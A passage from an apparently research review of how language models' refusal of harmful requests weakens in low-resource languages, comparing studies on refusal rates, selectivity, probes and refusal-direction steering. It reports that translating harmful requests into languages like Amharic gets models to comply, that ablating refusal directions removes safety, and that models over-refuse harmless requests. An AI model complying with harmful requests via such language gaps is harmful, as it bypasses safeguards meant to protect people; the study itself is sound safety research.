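Word order looks like a confounder, because languages that put the verb last are more common in the lower tiers and models refused less often in them within every tier. With so many properties to try, though, one could easily fit this well by chance. Word order also explains little of the gradient. In every row, refusal is 36 to 43 points lower in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones, while the two groups in each pair of rows never differ by more than 14 points within a tier, so family, script or word order alone can't account for the drop.

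This is a serious problem for the strongest version of the third view, but the table has gaps. No low-resource language in the sample is both Indo-European and written in the Latin alphabet, so nobody can hold both family and script constant. No medium-resource language in the sample uses the Latin alphabet either. The table also can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effects of safety examples and translation quality, which probably get worse as text becomes scarcer.

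### What statistical control can do

The usual remedy is a regression, which estimates the effect of text while holding the other measured factors constant. It works poorly when those factors predict the amount of text well. If they account for a share R² of the variation in text between languages, the variance of the estimated effect of text grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − R²)

With an R² of 0.8, the variance inflation factor is five. A researcher would need about 115 languages to get the precision that 23 would give if the amount of text were uncorrelated with the other variables. The number would be higher still if some of the languages were related.

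Studying more languages would not solve every problem. Developers rarely publish how many safety examples they used in each language, so a regression usually cannot control for that number. A regression can also control for too much. If scarce text causes high fertility and high fertility weakens refusal, including fertility in the regression would hide part of the effect of scarce text on refusal.

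Comparing models within a single language avoids many of these difficulties. Bengali has the same grammar and script in every model, but it needs 1.6 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 4.5 times with Qwen2.5's. A better comparison would use a series of models from one developer, trained on different amounts of Bengali text, with little else changed.

Plotting refusal against ability avoids errors in token counts, and it also helps here because anything that weakens both equally, as a difficult script might, largely cancels out. The third view is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that scarce text causes unsafe behavior than to the claim that refusal falls further than ability. Factors that affect one more than the other can still distort the comparison. For example, a shortage of safety examples in Khmer would lower refusal but not exam scores, and a clumsy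 translation could hide the danger in a request while leaving the rest clear.

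## Does refusal fall faster than ability as text becomes scarce?

Aziz and colleagues measured refusal rates in 23 languages, which is enough to plot at least the refusal curve. They took the harmful and harmless requests used by Wang and colleagues, translated them into nine more languages with Google Translate, and gave them to three open models of similar size: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model received 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language, and GPT-4o mini judged which answers were refusals.

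Averaged over the three models, harmful refusal was 87.9% in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages.

### The shape of the refusal curve

Tier averages hide much of the curve, so the next table lists ten of the languages separately. Most of the web shares come from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of translation and grammar in 30 languages, and are percentages of pages in an early 2026 edition of Common Crawl. The upper limits for Amharic and Yoruba come from *UnifiedCrawl* (2024), which selected languages that each made up less than 0.004% of Common Crawl.

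| Language | Share of web pages (%) | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06 | 89.5 | 92.7 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| Japanese | 5.72 | 80.8 | 57.0 | 89.7 | 75.8 |
| French | 4.61 | 85.1 | 90.7 | 95.3 | 90.4 |
| Polish | 2.04 | 87.6 | 80.6 | 94.9 | 87.7 |
| Korean | 0.84 | 77.3 | 50.5 | 88.3 | 72.0 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 82.5 | 79.7 | 93.5 | 85.2 |
| Thai | 0.37 | 81.5 | 71.3 | 92.8 | 81.9 |
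| Khmer | 0.009 | 31.1 | 44.8 | 74.3 | 50.1 |
| Amharic | below 0.004 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 72.7 | 29.0 |
| Yoruba | below 0.004 | 43.5 | 20.8 | 66.6 | 43.6 |

Apart from Japanese and Korean, refusal falls slowly at first as text becomes scarcer, then faster. Thai has 111 times fewer pages than English, and its average refusal is 11.5 points lower, or about 6 points per tenfold reduction in text. Khmer has 41 times fewer pages than Thai, and its average refusal is 32 points lower, or about 20 points per tenfold reduction.

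The table has no language between Thai and Khmer, so it can't show whether refusal declines steadily or collapses somewhere between them. Nepali, Albanian, Tamil, Basque and Icelandic could fill the gap. Burkert and colleagues list each at between 0.03% and 0.06% of pages, but Aziz and colleagues tested none of them.

The Khmer share is also uncertain. Burkert and colleagues warn that the program that identifies each page's language probably misses pages in non-Latin scripts. If Khmer's true share were three times the listed one and the Thai figure were right, the drop from Thai to Khmer would be even steeper, at 28 points per tenfold reduction.

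Japanese and Korean depart from the pattern mainly on Llama, possibly because of the automatic judge that scored the answers. When Aziz and colleagues rescored them with a different judge, PolyGuard, Llama's refusal rate rose to about 95% in both languages. With a third judge, Qwen3Guard, the rate was only 7 or 8 points higher than the original. Whether Llama has a real weakness in these two languages depends on which judge scored the answers correctly.

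### Estimating the half-maximal dose

The simplest saturating curve from the first section gives a rough half-maximal dose for refusal. If refusal would be zero without any text in the language, and English is practically at the top of the curve, then each language supplies its own estimate:

half-maximal share = share of the language × (refusal in English − refusal in the language) / refusal in the language

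| Estimated from | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 0.036% | 0.11% | 0.020% |
| Khmer | 0.017% | 0.010% | 0.003% |

The two estimates for each model should agree if the curve fits, but they differ by a factor of two for Qwen, seven for Gemma and twelve for Llama. An estimate from Korean would put Llama's half-maximal share at 0.70%. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens with the same mix of languages as the web, the estimates in the table range from 0.3 to 11 billion tokens. That range is too wide to compare with a half-maximal dose for ability, even if someone had measured one for these models.

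The Khmer estimates are lower in every model, so refusal in Khmer is higher than the Thai results would predict. Either the true curve is less steep than the simple one, or refusal starts above zero, as it would if a model sometimes declined requests it couldn't read.

Refusal rates can also differ greatly between models in the same language. In English, the models are within 9 percentage points of one another, but in Amharic Qwen refuses 4.4% of harmful requests, Llama 9.8% and Gemma 72.7%. Gemma refuses about as often in low-resource languages (70.3% on average) as Llama does in medium-resource ones (69.8%). A language's share of the web is the same for every model, so it cannot explain these differences. Google may have trained Gemma on more Amharic text, on more safety examples in other languages, or with a tokenizer that handles Amharic better, and the refusal rates are consistent with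 any of these.

### When refusals stop tracking harm

Qwen refused harmful requests more often in Yoruba than in any other low-resource language tested. But it also refused 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba, so its selectivity (the harmful refusal rate minus the harmless one) was only 3.7 points. In Amharic it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, for a selectivity of −1.0 points.

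| Selectivity (points) | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.1 | 92.3 | 95.9 |
| Thai | 80.3 | 69.7 | 90.4 |
| Swahili | 13.9 | 37.8 | 85.2 |
| Khmer | 24.1 | 39.6 | 68.9 |
| Sinhala | 29.8 | 36.1 | 61.2 |
| Burmese | 21.1 | 32.2 | 51.1 |
| Yoruba | 3.7 | 11.0 | 36.2 |
| Amharic | −1.0 | 2.8 | 58.3 |

With about 500 requests of each kind, chance could produce a selectivity of 6 points in Yoruba or 3 in Amharic. So Qwen's refusals in these two languages may not depend on whether a request is harmful, although its internal activity still separates the two kinds of request, as the next section describes. A developer who looked only at how often Qwen refuses harmful requests would rank Yoruba first among its six low-resource languages, but Yoruba ranks fifth by selectivity.

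Yoruba is unusual in this respect. Excluding it lowers average harmless refusal in the low-resource tier from 9.9% to 6.5% but leaves harmful refusal at 43.9%, so the steep part of the curve does not depend on Yoruba.

Among the low-resource languages, sharing a script with English shows no consistent effect, though with only two Latin-script languages in the tier, these comparisons can't exclude one. On Qwen, harmful refusal averages 33.2% in those two, Swahili and Yoruba, and 26.6% in the other four, but the difference comes entirely from Yoruba, where the model also declines many harmless requests. On Llama, the Latin-script languages have the lower average, 29.7% against 33.9%. By selectivity, they do worse than the other four on Qwen (8.8 points against 18.5), slightly worse on Llama, and about the same on Gemma.

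### Refusal beside exam scores

Aziz and colleagues also gave the three models the Global-MMLU exam in four of the low-resource languages, so refusal and ability can be compared directly. A model that guesses scores 25%.

| Model | Measure | Swahili | Amharic | Sinhala | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Exam score (%) | 26.9 | 26.2 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| | Selectivity (points) | 13.9 | −1.0 | 29.8 | 3.7 |
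| Llama 3.1 8B | Exam score (%) | 34.5 | 30.3 | 33.4 | 25.3 |
| | Selectivity (points) | 37.8 | 2.8 | 36.1 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Exam score (%) | 28.9 | 23.1 | 27.7 | 23.0 |
| | Selectivity (points) | 85.2 | 58.3 | 61.2 | 36.2 |

Taken at face value, these scores suggest that ability falls long before refusal does, which is the opposite of what the first view predicts. The study reports no English scores, but if we assume that Gemma scores 70% in English, then in Swahili it keeps 9% of its English ability, measured from the guessing level, and 89% of its English selectivity.

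It is also hard to believe, because Gemma declined 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili and only 1.0% of harmless ones, and a model that could barely read Swahili could not tell them apart so well. Llama outscored Gemma on the exam in all four languages, but its refusals were less selective in all four. Either the exam requires much more than understanding a request, or something about how the researchers ran it made Gemma score below its ability. In both cases, the exam scores are a poor measure of whether a model can carry out the requests in the refusal test.

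The researchers used the exam to check that their method for improving refusal did not make the models less capable. The scores hardly changed. But a model that scores at the guessing level has almost no room to drop, so the result is little evidence that the method preserved ability in these languages.

### Floors and ceilings

Even a good exam would not solve the problem of scale, because the floor for safety is uncertain. Some models give few harmful answers even when they can hardly refuse. *Who Pays More for Safety?* compares four larger models with copies that lack the internal direction for refusal. In English, the altered copy of Gemma 3 27B gave unsafe answers to 83.8% of harmful requests, while the altered copy of Llama 3.3 70B did so for 30.5%. If every other answer counts as safe, Llama scores about 70% for safety with its refusal mechanism disabled.

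Gemma 2 refuses 97.9% of harmful requests in English and 92.8% in Thai, but the signal that triggers refusal might be much weaker in Thai than this small difference suggests. The refusal rate will barely change as long as the signal is strong enough for most requests. As text becomes scarcer, refusal rates would stay high for longer on blatantly harmful requests than on subtle ones, just as scores would stay high for longer on an easy exam than on a hard one. The small difference between English and Thai may therefore be partly due to how blatant the test requests are.

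The choice of test can also change the shape of the ability curve. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into each of 29 languages and back, and three other models judged how much of the meaning remained. Translation quality rose with the logarithm of a language's share of web pages, with a correlation of 0.86, so each tenfold increase in text went with a broadly similar improvement. But refusal hardly changes over the first two tenfold reductions in text from English, so one could conclude that ability starts to fall sooner than refusal.

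But the same models did very badly when Burkert and colleagues asked them whether sentences were grammatical. The best reached 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many models that translate competently score so close to guessing on this test that their scores can hardly fall further. Linguists wrote the sentences to fool language models, and each language had its own set, so the scores can't show how grammatical ability changes from one language to another. They do show that whether refusal or ability falls first depends a lot on what counts as ability.

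### Confused answers

A reply that makes no sense is neither a refusal nor harmful help, and studies count such replies in different ways. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in English and helps with the other 10. In a language with little text, it refuses 30, helps with 20 and answers 50 with nonsense.

| How the researcher scores safety | English (%) | Scarce language (%) | Drop (points) |
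|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals among all replies | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| All replies without harmful help | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Refusals among replies that make sense | 90 | 60 | 30 |

If ability fell by 40 points on a comparable scale, safety would fall faster than ability when measured by the first method and slower when measured by the other two. Many studies of harmful answers use the second method, which makes models look safer in languages they can't write.

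Aziz and colleagues use the first. They told the judge to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language replies as non-refusals unless they clearly declined. Their refusal curve may therefore fall too steeply where text is scarcest. Qwen's 4.4% refusal rate in Amharic could mean that it gave harmful help almost every time, or that it mostly wrote nonsense.

The same rule counts a garbled answer to a harmless request as a non-refusal, so a low refusal rate on these requests does not show that the model is still useful. The study is therefore weaker evidence against a general breakdown than it first appears.

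The measurements also become less reliable as text becomes scarcer. Wang and colleagues had tested the same three models on the same harmful requests in Yoruba, with a different judge. In their results Gemma complied with 56.6% of the requests, while Aziz and colleagues' results imply 33.4%. In English, the two studies differ by less than 2 percentage points for Gemma. People who checked 600 of the low-resource answers agreed with GPT-4o mini on 92.5% of them, but they counted 127 refusals where it had labelled 146, so true refusal rates are probably a little lower than the published ones.

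Qwen3Guard, one of the alternative judges, covers four of the six low-resource languages. For Qwen, it found about as many refusals of harmful requests as GPT-4o mini did, but far more refusals of harmless ones. This lowered Qwen's average selectivity in those languages from 22 points to 11.

The length limit may matter too. Each answer could have at most 128 tokens, and Qwen's tokenizer needs almost five times as many tokens for Hindi as for English. A Hindi answer could therefore hold only about as much content as 26 English tokens, and the judge would have missed any refusal or harmful detail that came later.

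### A comparison at moderate scarcity

For languages with more text, *Who Pays More for Safety?* measures both ability and safety in the same models. It measures ability with P-MMEval, a collection of multilingual tests unrelated to safety. It measures safety as the refusal mechanism's contribution on 315 harmful requests, estimated as before by comparing each model with its altered copy.

The next table expresses both measures as a percentage of their English levels. The five-language averages cover Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

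| Model | Ability, five languages | Safety, five languages | Ability, Thai | Safety, Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91 | 89 | 87 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90 | 100 | 85 | 96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 91 | 98 | 85 | 101 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93 | 96 | 90 | 98 |

In three of the models, ability falls by 7% to 10% outside English, while the contribution of refusal falls by at most 4%. Thai, which has the least web text of the five languages, has the lowest ability score in every model but no consistent loss of safety. These results fit the second view better than the first, and perhaps even fit Millidge's argument that judging is easier than doing. Llama is an exception on average across the languages, but not in Thai.

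Most of the differences in safety between languages are only a few points, and with 315 requests many of them could be due to chance. Easier tests would also have shown a smaller loss of ability. Even Thai's share of the web is 41 times Khmer's, so all these languages are on the flat part of the refusal curve. The comparison shows that refusal need not weaken before ability when text is moderately scarce, but it can't show what happens below 0.1% of the web.

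### What safety training costs in usefulness

Harmless refusal counts only outright refusals, but a model can also become less useful by giving vague or timid answers. *Who Pays More for Safety?* was designed mainly to measure this loss, using harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a program running on a computer. The original model and its altered copy both answered, and GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful answer without regard to safety. The safety cost in a language is the altered copy's win rate, with ties counting as half a win, so 50% means neither version is more helpful overall.

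The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the cost was in each language than in English, averaged over three sets of requests.

| Language | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +16.1 | +5.6 | −6.0 | −1.8 |
| Vietnamese | +20.1 | +11.6 | +1.8 | −10.4 |
| Arabic | +19.3 | +12.9 | +4.6 | −13.3 |
| Korean | +20.1 | +12.2 | +3.8 | −13.6 |
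| Thai | +21.1 | +12.5 | −1.2 | −12.4 |

The paper concludes that safety consistently has a greater downside for people who use other languages than for English speakers. That holds for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, but Llama shows almost no difference on average and Qwen3 shows the reverse. The researchers attribute Qwen3's result to a safety mechanism that fails to engage outside English. Their safety figures fit this explanation poorly, since the mechanism contributed 96% as much to Qwen3's safety in the five other languages as in English.

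The word "cost" can also mislead. Gemma's altered copy won only 17.5% of the time in English and about 37% in the other languages. So the original model gave better answers on balance in every language, though its advantage was smaller outside English.

Two checks support the finding for Gemma and Qwen2.5. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the average gap from English shrank from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5. On ordinary requests that do not sound dangerous, the gap fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. Most of the gap therefore seems to arise when a request comes close to triggering a refusal.

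To avoid relying on altered copies, the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model. Both learned from 60,000 multilingual instruction-and-answer examples. One then got 20,000 English safety examples, and the other got another 20,000 ordinary ones. The loss of usefulness was 57.9% in English but averaged 41.6% in four other languages, so the English safety examples reduced usefulness mainly in English. This agrees with the pattern in the released Qwen3, although the two sets of extra examples differed in language and quality as well as in whether they concerned safety.

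Safety cost is only loosely related to the amount of text. Chinese has 13 times as many web pages as Thai, but on Gemma their safety costs differ by only 5 points, while those of Chinese and English differ by 16. The main division is between English and the other languages, as one might expect if developers tune the boundary between safe and unsafe requests mostly in English.

Outright refusals explained most of the loss in helpfulness only on the hardest of the three sets. On the other two, the loss came mainly from less informative answers, which a refusal count would miss. Grading the quality of answers to harmless requests would therefore measure ability much better than counting refusals. Aziz and colleagues already have 500 such answers for each model in each of their 23 languages. If someone graded them for usefulness, we could compare refusal and ability in Khmer and Amharic on requests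 of the same form.

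## Do models fail to recognize harm, or fail to act on it?

A model that refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Khmer may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the two explanations support different views. If the model recognizes the harm and still answers, its understanding of Khmer is ahead of its safe behavior, as the first view predicts. If it doesn't recognize the harm, understanding and refusal have both failed, as the second view predicts. Neither result would be conclusive alone, because a model might recognize a dangerous topic from a word or two and still understand too little to help.

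### Reading harm from a model's activity

As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, 3,584 of them in Qwen2.5 7B. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results into a single score. Researchers use labelled requests to choose weights that give harmful requests high scores and harmless ones low scores. One simple choice is the average list for harmful requests minus the average list for harmless ones, which gives a harmfulness direction.

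The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 means the scores are no better than guessing.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 6. In English, harmful requests score 8, 9 and 10 and harmless ones score 2, 3 and 4, so the model makes no mistakes. If every score is 5 points lower in Khmer, the harmful requests score 3, 4 and 5 and the model refuses none of them, but the AUROC is still 1.

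A high AUROC also does not show that the model uses the information. The researchers supplied the labels and chose the probe's weights, so the probe may have found a pattern that has no influence on what the model writes.

### A weaker signal in the same direction

Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from their ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other thirteen. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, including some where the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests. They conclude that a complete lack of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

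Much as in the Khmer example, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones in all three models. When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness direction inside the model, refusals in low-resource languages increased, but they had to strengthen it more than in high-resource languages.

They then tried to correct the shift without retraining the models. They built a classifier from ten directions found in high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. If the classifier flagged a request, they strengthened the harmfulness direction while the model answered; otherwise, they weakened it. The table gives average selectivity in the six low-resource languages.

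| Model | Unmodified | Repaired, high-resource examples only | Repaired, with 32 target-language examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

Selectivity in the high-resource languages averages about 87 points, so the full repair closed roughly 39% of the gap. Llama got worse until the researchers added examples in the target language, which suggests its scores had shifted too far for a threshold set in other languages.

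Among the harmful requests that Gemma still didn't refuse, the classifier had missed the harm in 94%. In Qwen, the classifier had flagged 68% of such requests, but the model didn't refuse them even with the signal strengthened. Llama's remaining failures were split about evenly between the two kinds. So a better threshold would help Gemma most, while in Qwen something seems to go wrong after recognition.

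Qwen may have been unable to write a refusal in Amharic. The classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, but 52% of all harmful requests were flagged and still got no refusal, which looks like an especially clear failure to act. However, the automatic judge counted garbled replies as non-refusals, and native speakers who read Qwen's Amharic for another study reported severe corruption of the script.

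Restoring refusal is not enough to show that a model recognized harm. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, strengthened a latent-space direction taken from English requests in Qwen2.5 7B. At the strongest setting, refusal of harmful requests in Hausa rose from 4% to 55%, but the model also refused 50% of harmless ones, so the intervention had mostly made it more likely to refuse any request. In the smaller models, many apparent refusals were statements of uncertainty about the language.

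The repair by Aziz and colleagues was more selective, but it relied on a classifier, rather than the models themselves, to identify harmful requests. The classifier's success shows that the models' activity contains enough information to distinguish the harmful requests in this study from the harmless ones. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so the classifier might have separated the two groups mostly by topic.

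### Harmless requests that look harmful

A security team analyzing malicious software uses many of the same words as someone planning to spread it. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes can tell harmful requests from harmless ones in English. Probes trained on broad collections of both had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on similar collections. On 70 matched pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless request shared a topic and similar wording, the AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860, depending on the model. With their original thresholds, the probes flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in these pairs as harmful.

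The models had more information than these probes used. New probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested. A probe trained on easy examples can therefore detect the topic rather than the harm, even when the model represents both.

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) asked whether the same problem explains the good results in low-resource languages. They trained probes on English requests and applied them to translations into nine other languages. An easy set paired blatantly harmful requests with everyday instructions from Alpaca. A hard set came from XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones for contrast. Length alone separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy set, but was close to chance on the hard set, at 0.534.

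The table below shows the AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B, and the drop from the easy set to the hard set for both Qwen and Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for many languages. Translation quality is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the original English after a separate program run translates it back.

| Language | Tier in the study | Translation quality | Easy set, Qwen | Hard set, Qwen | Drop, Qwen | Drop, Aya |
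|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 100.0 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| French | high | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −0.005 |
| Spanish | high | 76.6 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Mandarin | high | 62.4 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Vietnamese | middle | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Arabic | middle | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Hindi | middle | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
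| Telugu | low | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.208 | 0.173 |
| Swahili | low | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.204 | 0.216 |
| Amharic | low | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.416 | 0.365 |

In Qwen, the average drop was 0.003 in English, 0.017 in the high-resource languages, 0.042 in the middle tier and 0.276 in the low-resource languages. The probe seemed to work almost perfectly everywhere on the easy set, but in Amharic it was barely better than guessing on the hard set.

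Bad translation does not seem to be the main reason for the drops. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese have nearly the same translation quality, but their drops in Qwen are 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. Across all nine languages, tier still predicted the size of the drop after Balani and Panda controlled for translation quality, with a partial correlation of about 0.7 in both models.

Tokenizer fertility is harder to rule out. When the researchers controlled for it as well, the partial correlation with tier fell to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya, and neither was statistically significant. Fertility was not a significant predictor either. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of tier and fertility, and scarce text may cause part of the drop by raising fertility. Fertility can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's tokenizer uses about as many tokens for each English word in Hindi (5.3)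 as in Amharic (5.2), but the drop in Amharic was six times as large as in Hindi.

#### What a failed transfer shows

The collapse might still be due more to the English probe than to the model. A probe trained in English can fail in Amharic because the model doesn't represent the harm, or because it represents the harm in a different direction. Balani and Panda didn't train probes in the other languages, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

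Their choice of layers adds to the doubt. For each set, they used the layer where the probe worked best in English, which in Qwen was layer 13 of 28 for the easy set and layer 23 for the hard one. Harrasse and colleagues found that languages share the most features in the middle layers and fewer near the output. Moving the probe to a later layer may therefore have made it more specific to English, lowering its scores in other languages even if the information was still there. The two sets also contain different harmful requests, so the harmless ones may not account for the whole drop.

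Probes trained separately in each language avoid part of this problem. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained such probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless copies with the dangerous phrases replaced. AUROC stayed at 0.85 or higher down to a tier that includes Swahili, but approached chance in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Replacing the phrases changes the vocabulary, so this is an easier test than XSTest. Still, the results suggest that an English probe underestimates how well a model recognizes harm in Swahili, and that recognition fails in some languages with less text.

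### How much of the English signal remains

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues measured the size of the signal as well as its direction. They subtracted a model's average activity on safe requests from its average on harmful ones, first in English and then in Twi, Amharic, Hausa and Swahili. The share of the English signal that a language retains is

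retained signal = cosine × (length of the language's difference / length of the English difference)

The cosine is 1 when the two differences point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in partly opposite directions. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the harmful requests to make the literal versions, then wrote localized versions in more natural and culturally familiar language. Each cell shows the percentage retained at layer 16, first for the literal version and then for the localized one.

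| Model | Twi | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7 / 2.4 | 2.1 / 1.9 | −0.6 / −2.9 | −7.4 / −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 / 4.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6 / 6.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 | 1.0 / −2.2 | −1.1 / −2.3 |

Every figure except the one for Swahili in Llama is below 10%, and about half are negative. Localizing the requests changed the result by at most about 3 points, so unfamiliar wording is not the main cause.

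Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts but do not route them to refusal, but their main measurement does not show this. What they call a refusal direction is the difference between the model's average activity on harmful and safe English requests, and they did not check which requests the model refused. A low score is therefore more naturally read as a sign that the harm registers weakly or differently. They also point out that the literal and localized versions produced nearly parallel differences, with cosines of 0.95 or higher. But both differences subtract the same average for safe requests, which makes them more alike, and two versions of a sentence would produce similar activity whether or not the model detected any harm.

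The safe requests are a more serious problem, because they were not translations of one another. The English requests came from a collection of safety prompts, the Twi from a set of translated sentences, and the others from collections of general instructions. Each difference therefore reflects how the collections vary in topic and style, as well as the effect of harm.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that harm changes a model's activity in exactly the same way in English and Swahili. In each language, topic and style add a further difference three times as large, and these two extra differences are perpendicular to each other and to the effect of harm. The retained signal would be

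1 / (1 + 3²) = 10%

even though the harm signal itself had survived completely. If the extra differences pointed in partly opposite directions, the result could be negative.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) avoided this by using the same pairs of harmful and harmless requests in every language. It studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. In a middle layer, the harmfulness directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam had an average cosine of 0.90 with the English one, but the differences between harmful and harmless requests were only 59% to 67% as long as in English. By the formula above, these languages retained about 53% to 60% of the English signal. The contrast with the African languages may come partly from the amount of text and Sarvam's focus on India, but the matched requests probably matter too.

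Recognizing harm and refusing were also nearly separate in Sarvam. The change in activity that accompanied refusal was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction in every layer, with cosines of 0.10 or less. Such a model could recognize harm and still fail to refuse. But the weaker harm signal in the Indian languages might itself prevent refusal, so the separation does not show whether the failure begins with recognizing harm or with acting on it.

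Measuring at a single layer can also mislead, because the English refusal direction can affect behavior in another language even when the two languages' directions look unrelated at that layer. In a test of Qwen2.5 14B, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* found that the refusal direction for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, was almost perpendicular to the English one at the standard layer but lined up better with it at later layers. Strengthening the English direction cut the model's compliance with harmful requests in Bashkir from 88% to 41%.

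### Which results conflict

Three of the studies tested Qwen2.5 7B in both Swahili and Amharic, so their results can be compared directly.

| Measurement on Qwen2.5 7B | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity before and after repair (points) | 13.9 → 46.2 | −1.0 → 21.8 |
| AUROC of English probe, easy set | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| AUROC of English probe, hard set | 0.786 | 0.561 |
| English signal retained, literal translation | −1.1% | −1.2% |

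Balani and Panda agree with Aziz and colleagues that, when the distinction is easy, harmful requests remain separable from everyday ones in both languages. They disagree about how far that result extends. The collapse on the hard set is compatible with the statement that harm is not completely absent from the models' activity. But it contradicts the title of the paper by Aziz and colleagues, which describes the failures as "not representation failures", unless the probe caused the collapse.

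The retained signal seems to contradict both. A weak signal can still have a high AUROC if scores vary little between requests, but a negative signal means that harmful requests scored lower, on average, than safe ones along the English direction. An AUROC of 0.991 means that they almost always scored higher, and changing the threshold can't reconcile the two figures. The most likely explanation is that Balani and Panda translated the same harmless requests into every language, while Oppong and colleagues used different ones. The two studies also used different layers and computed their directions differently.

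The probe's 0.991 on the easy set suggests that Qwen recognizes blatant requests in Swahili as harmful but fails to act on that, since the requests in the refusal test were similarly blatant. But refusal in English might depend on recognizing what someone intends to do, and the signal in Swahili might contain little more than the topic. Refusal would then fail because recognition had become too coarse to capture intent, and the downward shift in scores would be a result of that. Recalibration can't rule this out because, as Balani and Panda point out, even a weak signal can support a useful threshold.

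### A test that could decide

A better test would use pairs of requests on the same topic with similar wording, only one of which is harmful, translated by native speakers. Researchers would give them to one model in languages with very different amounts of training text. For each language, they would train a probe on the same number of pairs, choose the best layer separately, and test the probe on new pairs. They would also measure how much more often the model refuses the harmful requests than the harmless ones. A classifier trained only on the words would show how much of the probe's accuracy is possible without understanding the requests.

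If the probes kept separating the pairs in languages where selectivity collapsed, the models would be failing to act on information they have. If probe accuracy and selectivity declined together, the models would more likely be failing to recognize harm. Researchers could also ask the model, in each language, whether each request is harmful. A correct answer would show that the model can use the information, which a probe cannot show.

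The test would need a separate comprehension check, because misreading a request is different from understanding it and overlooking its harm. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) includes such a check, in which Gemini correctly identified what 70.4% of the requests were about. Restricting the analysis to those requests changed the main estimates for Spanish and Chinese by less than one percentage point.

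That restriction creates a bias of its own, since the language affects which requests a model understands. The Amharic requests that Qwen can restate are probably the plainest, which are also the easiest to recognize as harmful. Comparing them with all the English requests would make Qwen look safer in Amharic than it is. Researchers should compare these Amharic requests with the English versions of the same requests, and also report results for the full set.

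## Does the gap come from pretraining text or from safety training?

A model trains on two kinds of data in each language, pretraining text and safety examples. English has plenty of both and Yoruba has little of either, so comparing them can't show which shortage causes the gap in refusal rates. The next table gives invented refusal rates, in percent, under three assumptions about the cause.

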